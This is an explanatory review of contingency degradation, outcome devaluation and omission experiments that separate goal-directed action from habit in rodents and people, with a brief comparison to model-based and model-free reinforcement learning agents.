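# Contingency degradation experiments: telling goal-directed action from habit in animals, people and AI agents

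## What goal-directed action and habit are, and how the tests tell them apart

A contingency degradation experiment tests why an animal or person performs a learned action. The experimenter first trains the subject to do something that earns a reward, such as pressing a lever for food, and then gives the reward whether or not the subject does it. A subject that was acting to get the reward now has no reason to act, and should slow down or stop. If the action has become a habit, it should persist. Hammond tried the procedure in 1980 on rats that could press a lever as often as they liked, and researchers have since used it to study the brain, addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

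A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets may press because it knows that pressing brings pellets and it wants them. Or the sight of the lever may trigger a press because food followed presses in that box in the past. In either case, the rat would press steadily while the lever works and it is hungry, so watching it under those conditions can't show which explanation is right.

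According to *GOALIATH*, a theoretical paper on goals, Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an action is goal-directed if it meets a belief criterion and a desire criterion. The subject must show evidence of knowing how the behavior relates to the outcome, and evidence of wanting that outcome. Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, call the step from belief and desire to action a practical inference. The rat wants pellets and believes that pressing causes them, so it presses.

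A habit involves no such inference. The idea goes back to Thorndike's Law of Effect, which holds that an attractive outcome strengthens the link between a situation and the response the animal has just made in it. Perez and Dickinson (2019) stress in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that the learned link contains nothing about the outcome that strengthened it. A rat tends to press the lever in that box, but this tendency includes no information about pellets. Balleine writes in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that habits are "determined by their antecedents rather than their consequences", and adds that they are an efficient and useful way of dealing with routine problems. Habits can also produce the wrong action, as when a driver who means to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work drives straight to work, an example given by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues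 in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*.

### Outcome devaluation

One way to separate the two accounts is to remove the desire and leave the belief alone. Perez and Dickinson illustrate the method with an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the two kinds, until they refused it. This was the earned kind for some rats and the free kind for others. When the lever came back, the rats that had gone off the earned pellet pressed less than those that had gone off the free one. Both groups had been ill and had gone off a food, so the difference depended on which pellet the lever had produced, not on sickness or a general loss of appetite.

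No pellets arrived during the test. If they had, a purely habitual rat would have met a disgusting food straight after pressing, and that experience could have weakened the habit without the rat knowing beforehand what the lever would bring. With the pellets withheld, any difference in pressing has to come from what the rat learned in training. Other laboratories devalue the food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), rats had an hour's free access to either grain or chocolate pellets, then five minutes with two levers, neither of which delivered anything.

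A positive result in a devaluation test requires the belief as well as the desire, so saying that devaluation tests the desire is a simplification. A rat that does not know which pellet the lever brings cannot act on its new dislike. Dickinson and Pérez therefore require that the effect of devaluation depend on the relation between action and outcome, and the comparison with the free pellet is meant to show that it does.

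### Contingency and its four cases

Contingency degradation works from the other side. The rat stays hungry and the pellets stay good, and the experimenter changes what pressing does. The standard measure of the relation between a response and an outcome is

ΔP = P(outcome | response) − P(outcome | no response)

where the bar means "given". A positive ΔP means that responding makes the outcome more likely, and a negative one that responding makes it less likely. Since a rat at a lever has no separate trials, experimenters usually cut the session into seconds and treat each second as one with a press or one without. The rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* had 20-minute sessions of this kind. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, and during degradation a second without a press had the same chance.

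Four settings of the two probabilities cover the relevant procedures. The last two columns give the number of pellets a rat could expect in 20 minutes (1,200 seconds).

| Case | P(outcome, given a press) | P(outcome, given no press) | ΔP | Pellets if it presses every second | Pellets if it never presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 60 | 0 |
| Degradation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
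| Omission | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 60 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A real rat presses in some seconds and not in others. If it presses in a fraction *f* of the seconds, it gets an average of P(outcome | no response) + *f* × ΔP pellets per second. Each additional second with a press therefore changes the expected number of pellets by ΔP.

Goal-directed and habitual rats both press the lever in training, but they should respond differently to degradation. A goal-directed rat now gets its 60 pellets whatever it does, so once it has learned this, it should press less and save itself the effort. A habitual rat should go on pressing, because a press still produces a pellet one time in twenty, and each of those pellets strengthens the link between lever and press as it did in training.

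Omission gives a goal-directed rat a stronger reason to stop than degradation does, because every second with a press now loses it a chance of food. Balleine therefore expects pressing to fall faster under omission. A habitual rat should eventually stop too. In Perez and Dickinson's account of habit learning, rewarded presses strengthen the habit and unrewarded ones weaken it, and under omission no press earns anything. Because this weakening is gradual, the habitual rat should keep pressing for a while even though it loses food, so the test distinguishes habit from goal-directed action mostly by how long the rat takes to stop.

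Extinction has the same ΔP as degradation but is a much poorer test, because goal-directed and habitual rats both stop pressing. A goal-directed rat learns that no food is available, while a habitual rat's stimulus-response link weakens with every unrewarded press. Degradation is informative because ΔP falls to zero while P(outcome | response) stays at its training level. Devaluation tests are run in extinction, so pressing declines during them whether it is goal-directed or habitual. The experimenter therefore has to compare pressing for the devalued outcome with pressing for one that is still valued, before both rates fall to near zero.

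Perez and Dickinson point out that free pellets could reduce pressing without changing what the rat believes, because eating takes time. A rat that pressed in half of the seconds would have earned 30 pellets per session in training, but it receives 60 under degradation. Experimenters usually address this by training two levers with two kinds of pellet and giving only one kind free. If the free pellets are chocolate, they take just as long to eat when the rat is working for grain, but the ΔP for grain is still 0.05. A goal-directed rat should therefore abandon the chocolate lever and keep pressing the grain lever. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* adds a further safeguard, a five-minute choice between the two levers with no pellets.

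Persistence is harder to interpret than decline. Watson and colleagues object that researchers infer habit from the absence of goal-directed control, as though behavior had to be one or the other. An animal that keeps pressing may be confused, may never have learned which action produced which outcome, or may be exploring. The experiment may also have used too few animals to detect a real difference. Degradation tests have a further weakness, because the subject gains only rest by stopping. A person who presses a key for points gives up very little by continuing, and might continue even knowing that the key has no effect.

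### What authors mean by "contingency degradation"

The name covers more than one of these procedures. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* uses it for a ΔP of zero, where the outcome is equally likely with or without the action. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use it for a negative contingency. Their participants had a 0.6 chance of a reward in each second with a key press and 0.9 in each second without one, so ΔP was −0.3. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* applies the name to a contingency that free outcomes either reduce or make negative.

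In one of Molinero and colleagues' 120-second blocks, a person who responded every second could expect 72 rewards, and a person who never responded could expect 108. If the probability of reward had been 0.6 with or without a response, both would expect 72. Someone who keeps responding in the first situation loses rewards by doing so, which makes persistence better evidence of habit than it would be in the second. In a full omission test, responding cancels the outcome altogether, but in this design the key press still earns its reward 60% of the time, so a habit would not fade for lack of reward.

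*Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* uses another version of the test, in which responses produce nothing and free pellets arrive at the rate the animal earned them in the previous session. Only about 7% of the pellets fall within two seconds after a response. ΔP is therefore close to zero, but the response has also lost nearly all of its reward, so a drop in responding could partly reflect extinction of a habit. The term "contingency degradation" is best kept for cases where the response still produces the outcome and ΔP is zero. "Omission test" is best kept for cases where ΔP is negative, with a note if responding only lowers the chance of the outcome rather than preventing it.

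Devaluation and degradation tests can also give different results for the same subject. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures were no longer sensitive to contingency degradation but were still sensitive to devaluation.

### Ratio and interval schedules

Laboratories rarely reward every response, and the rule for which responses earn a reward affects whether a habit forms. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, define the two main families of these rules, which are called schedules. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends only on the number of responses. In the random version, each response has a fixed chance of reward, for instance 1 in 20. A rat that presses 20 times a minute earns one pellet a minute on average, and one that presses 60 times earns three.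 If *B* is the number of presses per minute and *n* is the chance of reward per press, the rate of reward is *nB*, which increases linearly with *B*.

An interval schedule also depends on time. A pellet becomes available after, say, 60 seconds on average, and stays available until the next press. Perez and Dickinson compare this to nectar, which builds up again after an animal takes it. Pressing faster shortens only the time between a pellet becoming available and the rat collecting it. They give the rate of reward as *B*/(*tB* + *a*), where *B* is the rate of pressing, *t* is the average interval and *a* depends on how the animal spaces its presses. If *t* is one minute and *a* is 1, a rat that triples its pressing from 20 to 60 times a minute earns about 3% more food, 0.98 pellets a minute instead of 0.95.

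At 20 presses a minute, the two schedules are almost the same on the measures considered so far. On each, the rat gets about one pellet a minute, about one press in twenty produces a pellet, and no pellet comes without a press, so ΔP is positive and nearly equal. The schedules differ in how much food an extra press brings, and Dickinson and colleagues showed in 1983 that this affects rats. They paired each rat on an interval schedule with one on a ratio schedule that had the same chance of reward per press, then devalued the food. Only the ratio-trained rats pressed less. The result was the same when the experimenters matched the rate of reward instead. In a study by Reed (2001), people pressing a space bar in an imaginary investment task also judged their presses more effective on a ratio schedule than on a matched interval schedule. Subjects evidently learn more about their actions than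 ΔP, so a degradation result should be interpreted in light of the earlier training schedule and, on some evidence, the amount of training.

### The same distinction in artificial agents

Perez and Dickinson compare goal-directed action and habit with two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from reward. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what the results are worth, and works out its choice from that when it has to act. A model-free agent stores a running average of the reward that has followed each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest average. If the outcome loses its value, the model-based agent can change its choice at once, but the model-free agent has to take the action and get the devalued outcome again before its average changes.

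Watson and colleagues report the objection to this pairing that a stored average is still an estimate of value, whereas a habit in the strict sense involves no evaluation of consequences. Whether or not the objection holds, an artificial agent can be in the rat's position. It learns a means to an end in training, and then circumstances change so that the means no longer serves that end. We cannot tell from the agent's past success whether it was using the means because it worked.

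## Rodent experiments in which free outcomes reduce an action

### Hammond's experiments

Experimenters had given free food to trained animals before Hammond, but it was hard to tell why the animals then slowed down. *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency* (Scott, 1982) describes an experiment that Herrnstein published in 1966. A pigeon learned to peck a lit disc for food, which came with the first peck once 11 seconds had passed since the last delivery. Herrnstein then gave the food every 11 seconds whatever the pigeon did. The pigeon pecked more slowly but did not stop. Herrnstein thought it kept pecking because it pecked so often that food tended to arrive soon after a peck anyway, and slowed because the food no longer followed the peck immediately. Scott points out that it may instead have slowed because pecking no longer made food more likely. The switch to free food had changed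 both the timing of the food and its contingency on pecking.

How fast the animal presses also partly determines the contingency, so an experimenter who wants to compare two contingencies can't hold them steady. On the one-minute interval schedule described earlier, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets food for about 5% of its presses, and one that presses 60 times a minute gets it for less than 2%.

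Some researchers had set the two probabilities directly, but most used electric shock. In an experiment Neffinger and Gibbon published in 1975, rats that had learned to press a lever to avoid shocks began to get them whether or not they pressed. Half the rats stopped pressing. The rest kept pressing as long as any shocks came, and pressed more when the shocks were more frequent, so the shocks were affecting their behavior independently of any contingency.

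Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, rewarded rats with water and divided each session into unsignaled one-second intervals. Water came with one fixed probability if the rat pressed at least once in an interval and with another if it did not, so the probabilities did not depend on how fast the rat pressed. Hammond could also raise the probability of free water without changing the probability of water for pressing, and therefore concluded that extinction could not explain a decline in pressing when the two probabilities were equal (a zero contingency).

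Hammond first trained all 57 rats to press under a high positive contingency, then moved them to a weaker, zero or negative one. In the first experiment, the probability of water was initially 0.05 with a press and 0 without one. When Hammond raised the probability without a press to 0.05, pressing fell sharply in every rat but did not disappear.

In the second experiment, two groups started from the same probabilities of water, 0.05 with a press and 0 without one. One group moved to the zero contingency and the other to an omission test, in which water came with probability 0.05 only if the rat did not press. Pressing fell much further under omission. Two more groups started from 0.12 and 0. For one, free water then arrived with probability 0.08, which cut ΔP from 0.12 to 0.04, while for the other ΔP fell to zero. The zero contingency reduced pressing significantly more, although the two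 groups' response rates overlapped considerably.

Rats thus pressed less when the contingency was lower, but the rats on the zero contingency also received more free water than the rats for which ΔP was 0.04, so they may have been less thirsty. Thirst does not explain why the omission rats pressed even less. A rat on the zero contingency got about three deliveries a minute however it behaved, while a rat on omission got fewer than that if it pressed at all. But omission also takes away the reward for pressing, so part of the extra fall could be extinction.

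Scott raises another difficulty, which applies to every experiment of this type. A rat that presses in every second never gets free water, so nothing has changed for it. A rat that presses in nine out of ten seconds during a 20-minute session has only 120 seconds without a press, and gets about six free deliveries. A very fast rat may therefore persist because it has had little evidence of the new contingency, and an observer could mistake this for habit. Hammond also asked whether it is reasonable to count a five-second pause as five occasions of not responding. The experimenter chooses the length of the unit, and the rat may divide up time differently.

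### Two actions and two outcomes

Hammond's rats worked for the same water that they got free, so drinking the extra water could have reduced their pressing. Balleine and Dickinson controlled for this in a 1998 experiment, which Perez and Dickinson describe. Rats pressed a lever for one of two foods, and each press had a 0.05 probability of delivering it. Food then also arrived free, with the same probability in each second without a press. Rats that got the other food free pressed faster than rats whose free food was the one they were already earning.

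In the version now common, each rat learns two actions and serves as its own comparison. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* followed these steps with 30 rats, ten of which had received only saline injections and served as controls:

1. The hungry rats learned to collect pellets from a food tray. In each of two sessions, 20 grain and 20 chocolate pellets arrived at random times, with the levers withdrawn.
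2. The rats learned two actions in separate daily sessions, at least two hours apart, with one lever present in each. For half of them the right lever earned chocolate and the left lever grain, and for the other half it was the reverse. At first every press paid. The chance then dropped every two days, to 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and finally 1 in 20.
3. After devaluation tests and a day of retraining, the free pellets began. Each lever went on earning its own kind of pellet, and one kind also arrived free, at the second-by-second probabilities given earlier (0.05 with a press and 0.05 without). The free pellets came in both daily sessions, whichever lever was present. The free kind was chocolate for half the rats and grain for the rest.
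4. After five days of this, the rats had both levers for five minutes, and no pellets came. Five more days of free pellets followed, and then a second five-minute test.

Suppose the free pellets are chocolate. The table gives the pellets a rat could expect in a 20-minute session of the third step.

| Lever present | Rat presses every second | Rat presses in half of the seconds | Rat never presses |
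|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate lever | 60 chocolate | 60 chocolate | 60 chocolate |
| Grain lever | 60 grain | 30 grain, 30 chocolate | 60 chocolate |

Pressing the chocolate lever changes nothing, while pressing the grain lever replaces that second's chance of chocolate with an equal chance of grain. Pressing should therefore decrease only on the chocolate lever.

The rat has less reason to press for grain than it did in training, though. It now gets 60 pellets a session whatever it does, so pressing only gets it grain in place of chocolate. If it likes the two about equally, it might reasonably slow down on both levers, and the difference in press rates could be small.

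Before the free pellets began, the control rats in this experiment pressed the lever that was about to lose its contingency an average of 34.8 times a minute and the other lever 38.7 times, a difference small enough to be chance. Over the ten days of free pellets, they pressed both levers less, but the decline was no greater on the degraded lever. They showed no reliable preference in either five-minute test, although they had passed the devaluation test a few days earlier. The rats that had received the higher dose of cocaine did press the degraded lever less in the second test.

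*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* suggests that the control rats learned slowly because the two pellets were so alike, and notes that the effect can take many sessions to appear. Similar pellets can't be the whole explanation, because *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model* (Natsheh and Shiflett, 2015) also used grain and chocolate pellets, with the same probability of free food, for only four or five days. In a ten-minute test with both levers and no pellets, its 17 control rats clearly favored the lever whose contingency was intact (*p* = 0.001). The two studies used different strains of rat, and the group of ten in *A Closer Look* may have been too small to show a modest effect. Healthy rats with a modest amount of training sometimes fail this test, so failure alone is poor evidence that an animal has formed a habit.

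### Other explanations of the decline

When the degraded action does fall more than the other, the two-outcome design removes some explanations and leaves others standing.

The total is 60 pellets per session with either lever, at any rate of pressing, so general fullness and time spent eating can't explain a difference between the levers. Monkey studies use the same control. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets worked at a touchscreen for one kind of juice, and in the comparison session the free juice was a different kind.

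But fullness can also be specific to one food, and the design does not rule that out. In a session with the chocolate lever, the rat eats 60 chocolate pellets of 45 milligrams each, or 2.7 grams. When Natsheh and Shiflett gave their control rats unlimited chocolate pellets for half an hour, the rats ate about 9.5 grams. By the end of a degradation session, a rat could press less because it is partly tired of chocolate. This would be a devaluation effect that looks like a contingency effect. Testing the rat on another day, before it has eaten any pellets, avoids this problem.

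The rat may also come to associate the chamber itself with food. In a simple version of this idea, a rat that expects free pellets waits by the tray and neglects the lever. The two-outcome design controls for this because the free pellets come in both sessions and should keep the rat at the tray equally in each.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a more specific version, in which the chamber and the action compete to predict each kind of pellet. In seconds without a press, the rat learns to expect chocolate from the chamber alone, with probability 0.05. Chocolate is equally likely when the rat presses, so the press adds nothing to the prediction. Grain comes only after a press, so the press remains a good predictor of grain. If learning runs to completion, what each action predicts beyond the chamber is P(outcome | response) − P(outcome | no response),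 or ΔP. The two-outcome design can't exclude this version, because it also implies that only the chocolate action will fall. But it is hardly a rival explanation, because it proposes a way for rats to learn ΔP. It would also explain the stronger effect in the cocaine-treated rats, because repeated cocaine is known to speed up learning about what signals food.

Using two outcomes does not rule out extinction if pressing stops earning anything, as in the experiment on social isolation described earlier. Some recent work with one outcome has the same problem. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, Mukherjee, Rougeux and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press for pellets that became available once a minute on average. One group then continued on this schedule, while the other received pellets at random times, also once a minute on average, regardless of pressing.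 Both groups could get about the same amount of food, which controls for fullness and eating time, but a decline in the second group's pressing could still be extinction.

### Testing with and without outcomes

If an animal presses the degraded lever less while free pellets are still arriving, it may be using what it learned on earlier days, or it may be learning from or reacting to the pellets it is getting now. Researchers separate these explanations with a later probe test in which no outcomes arrive. Any preference between the levers must then come from earlier learning, as in a devaluation test.

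A deficit can be absent during the sessions with free outcomes and appear only in the later probe, when no outcomes are delivered. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, some rats received a drug to silence a pathway between two brain regions, and others received saline. Both groups pressed less on the degraded lever during the sessions with free outcomes, but only the saline rats still did so in the probe. The drug-treated rats could adjust their pressing only while outcomes were there to guide them.

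Outcomes can also hide learning. A free pellet may briefly push the animal toward one action, which can work against what it has learned about the contingency. For this reason, *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* treated the probe as its main test. Its cocaine-treated rats showed no difference between the levers during ten days of sessions with free pellets, and the difference appeared only in the second probe.

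An older experiment with pigeons gives another reason to distinguish the immediate effect of free food from its effect on later behavior. *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement* (Epstein and Skinner, 1980) describes hungry pigeons that pecked at a moving dot because the dot came before food. When the food was no longer related to the dot, pecking dropped nearly to zero. When the experimenters then stopped the food altogether, the birds started pecking again, at nearly 200 pecks a minute, before slowing in later sessions. Free food had suppressed the pecking without removing the tendency to peck. The birds had never needed to peck to get food, so the result may not fully apply to a rat that presses a lever to earn it.

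Probes have their own weaknesses. As in devaluation tests, pressing soon declines on both levers, so Mukherjee and colleagues analyzed only the first five minutes of their 15-minute probes. Rats can also notice that the free pellets have stopped. If each second without a press normally has a 0.05 chance of bringing a free pellet, a rat that sits still for a minute has less than a 5% chance of getting none. A rat that presses to get chocolate, and notices that free chocolate has stopped, has some reason to try the chocolate lever again. Equal pressing on both levers in a probe is therefore only weak evidence of habit, though a clear preference for the intact lever is good evidence that the rat has learned about the contingency.

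### Whether free outcomes weaken the response-outcome association

A rat that stops pressing the lever for chocolate may have lost the association between pressing and chocolate. Or it may still know that pressing brings chocolate, but have also learned that chocolate comes without pressing. In the second case the rat's knowledge would be more accurate, since P(outcome | response) has not changed.

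Crimmins, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Response-independent outcome presentations weaken the instrumental response-outcome association*, combined the two standard tests to find out whether free outcomes weaken the association between an action and its outcome. They first degraded one of two actions and then devalued an outcome. If rats perform the degraded action even less after its outcome loses value, they must still connect the two. In all three experiments, free outcomes selectively reduced the action that earned the same outcome. In the first two, which used the ordinary pair of levers, the degraded action was still sensitive to devaluation, as though the association were intact.

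Results from two-lever experiments could have another explanation. Each lever has its own place in the chamber and is paired with its own food, so it can become a signal for that food, as the dot did for Epstein and Skinner's pigeons. A rat that no longer wants chocolate might then avoid the chocolate lever without knowing what pressing it does. For their third experiment, Crimmins and colleagues used a single upright lever that the rats could push left for one outcome and right for the other. Because this lever was paired with both foods, it could not signal one in particular. Free outcomes again reduced the action that earned the same outcome, but this time the degraded action was no longer sensitive to devaluation, while the intact one still was. They concluded that degradation can weaken one response-outcome association without affecting others.

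The third experiment is the better test because it removes the lever signals that could have produced the earlier results. A possible weakness is that degradation had already reduced the action, which left less room for devaluation to reduce it further. But degradation had also reduced actions in the first two experiments, and devaluation still affected those.

The conclusion goes against an older view that response-outcome associations survive extinction and the replacement of one outcome with another. Researchers had inferred this because devaluing the original outcome still reduces responding after either treatment. Rescorla (1996) considered the possibility that the associations weaken and then recover over the several days that devaluation takes, but concluded, in the words of the paper's title, that "response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments". However,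 the objection from the third experiment also applies to any of these experiments that used separate levers or chains.

The saline-treated control rats that passed a devaluation test and then failed a degradation test had learned on two separate levers. They may therefore have avoided the lever paired with the unwanted pellet without using any knowledge of what pressing it would produce. This possibility makes their devaluation result weaker evidence of goal-directed action, and the two tests may not have measured the same thing.

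## Rodent experiments on how much training makes an action insensitive

In 1998, Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith gave rats either brief or long training at pressing a lever for food, then an omission test in which pressing lost them food. The rats with long training were less sensitive to the new rule, as expected if practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* sets out the usual view that this change depends on both the amount of training and the reward schedule, and that interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules do.

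It is harder to say how much training makes an action insensitive. Laboratories count training in sessions, but a session may end after 20 rewards in one laboratory and 50 in another. They also use different tests, and an animal's action can be sensitive in one test and insensitive in another.

### Omission tests in mice after short and long training

Paget-Blanc, Cavaccini and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral inflexibility through overtraining is mediated by reduced mGluR1/5 signaling capacity*, trained male mice to poke their noses into a hole for chocolate or sugar pellets. Every mouse began with two sessions in which each poke earned a pellet, then had three on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. One group then had four sessions on a 60-second interval schedule, and the other had 18. The first two sessions ended after ten pellets and the later ones after 20, so a short-trained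 mouse could earn up to 160 pellets and an overtrained mouse up to 440.

The omission test took two days. On the first day, poking still earned pellets during a 30-minute session. On the second, a pellet arrived every 20 seconds as long as the mouse did not poke, and each poke restarted the 20 seconds. The ten short-trained mice went from 9.4 pokes a minute to 5.2, while the eight overtrained mice showed no reliable change, going from 10.8 to 10.4.

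The overtrained mice missed most of the available food because they kept poking. A mouse that never poked would have received 90 pellets in the half hour. If pokes came at random moments, a mouse making 5.2 a minute would receive about 33 pellets, and one making 10.4 a minute only about 10. Real mice may poke in bursts, which would leave longer gaps between pokes and bring more food. But Paget-Blanc and colleagues found that the short-trained mice received more pellets than the overtrained ones.

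With so few pellets, a mouse that keeps poking also gets little evidence that waiting brings food. Scott raised the same difficulty about rats that press very fast. This lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation here, because the two groups poked at similar rates before the rule changed, and only one slowed down.

Other mice given the same training took a devaluation test. Short-trained mice poked 2.2 times a minute after eating their fill of the pellets they had worked for and 6.0 times after eating the other kind. Overtrained mice poked 5.5 and 4.1 times respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Long training had made the mice insensitive on both tests.

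Paget-Blanc and colleagues then looked for the cause in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that many researchers associate with habits. They studied mGluR5, a receptor there through which nerve cells respond to the chemical messenger glutamate. The omission session raised the activity of a signaling protein linked to this receptor by 57% in short-trained mice, but not in overtrained ones. The two groups had not differed before the rule changed. Paget-Blanc and colleagues reasoned that long training might overstimulate the receptor until it no longer responded properly to a change. If so, damping the receptor late in training should keep the mice flexible. To test this, they infused either a damping drug or an inactive fluid before three of the later training sessions, and repeated the omission test with a larger group of mice.

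| Group | Mice | Pokes per minute when poking earned food | Pokes per minute under omission | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 8 | 17.3 | 11.0 | −37% |
| Overtraining, inactive infusion | 19 | 14.9 | 15.1 | +2% |
| Overtraining, receptor-damping drug | 15 | 17.1 | 12.4 | −28% |

The overtrained mice without the drug again failed to slow down. Those with the drug slowed down almost as much as the short-trained mice, even though they had trained as much and poked as often during training as the other overtrained mice. However, the drug did not restore sensitivity to devaluation. This part of the experiment had only 17 mice, so it could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign of one.

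In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found a similar change after much less training. They held each mouse's head still so that, in later experiments, they could watch the same brain cells through a microscope for many days. The mice pressed a lever for drops of a diluted chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. At first every press earned a drop, and each mouse continued until it had made 50 presses on two days in a row, which took about five days on average. After one day on a 15-second interval schedule, one group had two days on a 30-second schedule and the other had seven, in one-hour sessions.

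In the devaluation test, the mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavor they had worked for than after drinking the other flavor, while the overtrained mice, with seven days, pressed equally after either. The omission test used Paget-Blanc and colleagues' 20-second rule but lasted an hour. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more in a ten-minute probe the next day, when no drinks came.

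Manusky and colleagues retrained the mice on the 30-second schedule between the two devaluation days and again before the omission test. By that test, the two groups had therefore had at least four and nine sessions on the schedule, up from the original two and seven days, and the mice with less training were still flexible.

The omission result from Manusky and colleagues is also less clear than the one from Paget-Blanc and colleagues, who compared each mouse's poking under omission with its own poking the day before. Manusky and colleagues compared the two groups' pressing during omission. If extra training had made the overtrained mice press faster, some of the difference between the groups would have been there before the rule changed. The devaluation result does not have this weakness, because each mouse was compared with itself.

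Manusky and colleagues also silenced the dorsolateral striatum. They used a virus to give cells in this region an artificial receptor, then injected a drug that quiets cells with that receptor. Control mice received the drug and a virus without the receptor. Mice with seven days of training and a silenced striatum behaved like mice with two days. They pressed less for a devalued drink, and under omission they pressed less and received more drinks than the overtrained controls. Silencing the region in mice with two days of training did not change the result of either test.

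The drug acted only during the tests, after training had ended, and the mice received no drinks in the devaluation test that could have helped them relearn what the lever did. The overtrained mice must therefore have kept some knowledge of what pressing would bring, but they no longer used it when the striatum was working normally.

### Whether failing an omission test shows a habit

Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues object in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021) that a well-learned goal-directed action could also fail an omission test. After long training, an animal has a great deal of evidence that its action works, so it may need more evidence to learn that the action no longer does.

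Suppose a rat estimates the chance that a press will bring a pellet from its whole experience with the lever. After 200 presses and 10 pellets, its estimate is 0.05. Another 100 presses without a pellet lower the estimate to 0.033. A second rat that has made 1,000 presses and earned 50 pellets also starts at 0.05, but 100 presses without a pellet lower its estimate only to 0.045. The second rat would keep pressing for longer, even though it was acting on a belief about the lever. A rat that gave more weight to recent events would adjust faster, so the size of this effect depends on how rats combine old and new evidence.

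The objection also applies to true degradation, which requires the animal to learn something new about its action. Devaluation avoids it, because the animal only has to combine what it already knows about the lever with its new dislike of the food. In both mouse studies, the overtrained animals also failed the devaluation test, which makes habit the more likely explanation of their persistence under omission.

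The main reason for doubt is that overtrained mice given the receptor drug adjusted to omission but stayed insensitive to devaluation. Paget-Blanc and colleagues suggest that the receptor matters for adapting to new contingencies, which a devaluation test does not require. On this reading, long training separately made the mice worse at learning a new rule and stopped the value of the food from guiding their poking. An omission test would then detect the first change and could mislead an experimenter who wanted to know about the second.

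Another explanation is that the treated mice were still acting from habit, and the drug sped up the gradual weakening that omission causes. They would then slow down without knowing that waiting brought food. A true degradation test would help separate the explanations, because the response would still earn its reward at the usual rate.

### The amounts compared

Much longer training does not always make an action insensitive. *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (Garr and Delamater, 2019) reports an experiment in which rats had to press a left lever and then a right one. Each correct pair of presses earned a pellet, and any other order earned nothing. One group had 20 daily sessions and the other had 60. Sessions ended after 50 pellets or half an hour, so each rat could earn up to 1,000 pellets in the first group and 3,000 in the second during this phase.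 Garr and Delamater call the 20 sessions "moderate" training, although Manusky and colleagues call seven sessions overtraining.

After 60 sessions the rats' behavior looked more automatic. They made the correct pair of presses more often, produced fewer other combinations, and varied less in how long they took to start. Yet both groups made fewer correct pairs when they had just eaten their fill of the pellet they were working for than when they had eaten their fill of a different pellet. The statistical evidence for this effect was weaker in the group with 60 sessions.

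The extra training changed where in the sequence the rats hesitated. When the earned pellet was devalued, rats with 20 sessions took longer to make the first press, and rats with 60 sessions took longer between the first press and the second. This counts against Dezfouli and Balleine's 2013 theory that an animal decides whether to begin a practiced sequence and then runs through the rest without considering the outcome, because the rats with 60 sessions seemed to consider the outcome in the middle of the sequence. Fast and uniform behavior is therefore poor evidence of the kind of habit that devaluation and degradation tests measure.

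*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews another case from Bouton's laboratory. Rats pressed a lever for pellets on a 30-second interval schedule, but only during 30-second tones. The experimenters trained groups for 4, 22 or 66 sessions and then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness. All the groups then pressed less, although the rats trained for 66 sessions had made about 1,054 rewarded presses. Bouton estimates that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is available throughout the session.

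The table sets these results side by side. Reward totals marked "up to" assume that every session ran to its limit.

| Study | Animal and schedule | Shorter training | Longer training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paget-Blanc and colleagues | Mice, 60-second interval | 4 sessions, up to 160 rewards including earlier stages | 18 sessions, up to 440 rewards including earlier stages | Omission | Short: 9.4 to 5.2 pokes a minute. Long: 10.8 to 10.4 |
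| Paget-Blanc and colleagues | As above | As above | As above | Devaluation | Short: sensitive. Long: insensitive |
| Manusky and colleagues | Mice, 30-second interval | 2 sessions | 7 sessions | Devaluation | Short: sensitive. Long: insensitive |
| Manusky and colleagues | As above | At least 4 sessions, with retraining | At least 9 sessions, with retraining | Omission, then probe | Long training: more presses in both, and fewer rewards under omission |
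| Bouton | Rats, 30-second interval, lever always available | – | About 360 rewards | Devaluation | Insensitive |
| Bouton | Rats, 30-second interval, only during 30-second tones | 4 or 22 sessions | 66 sessions, about 1,054 rewards | Devaluation | Sensitive at every amount |
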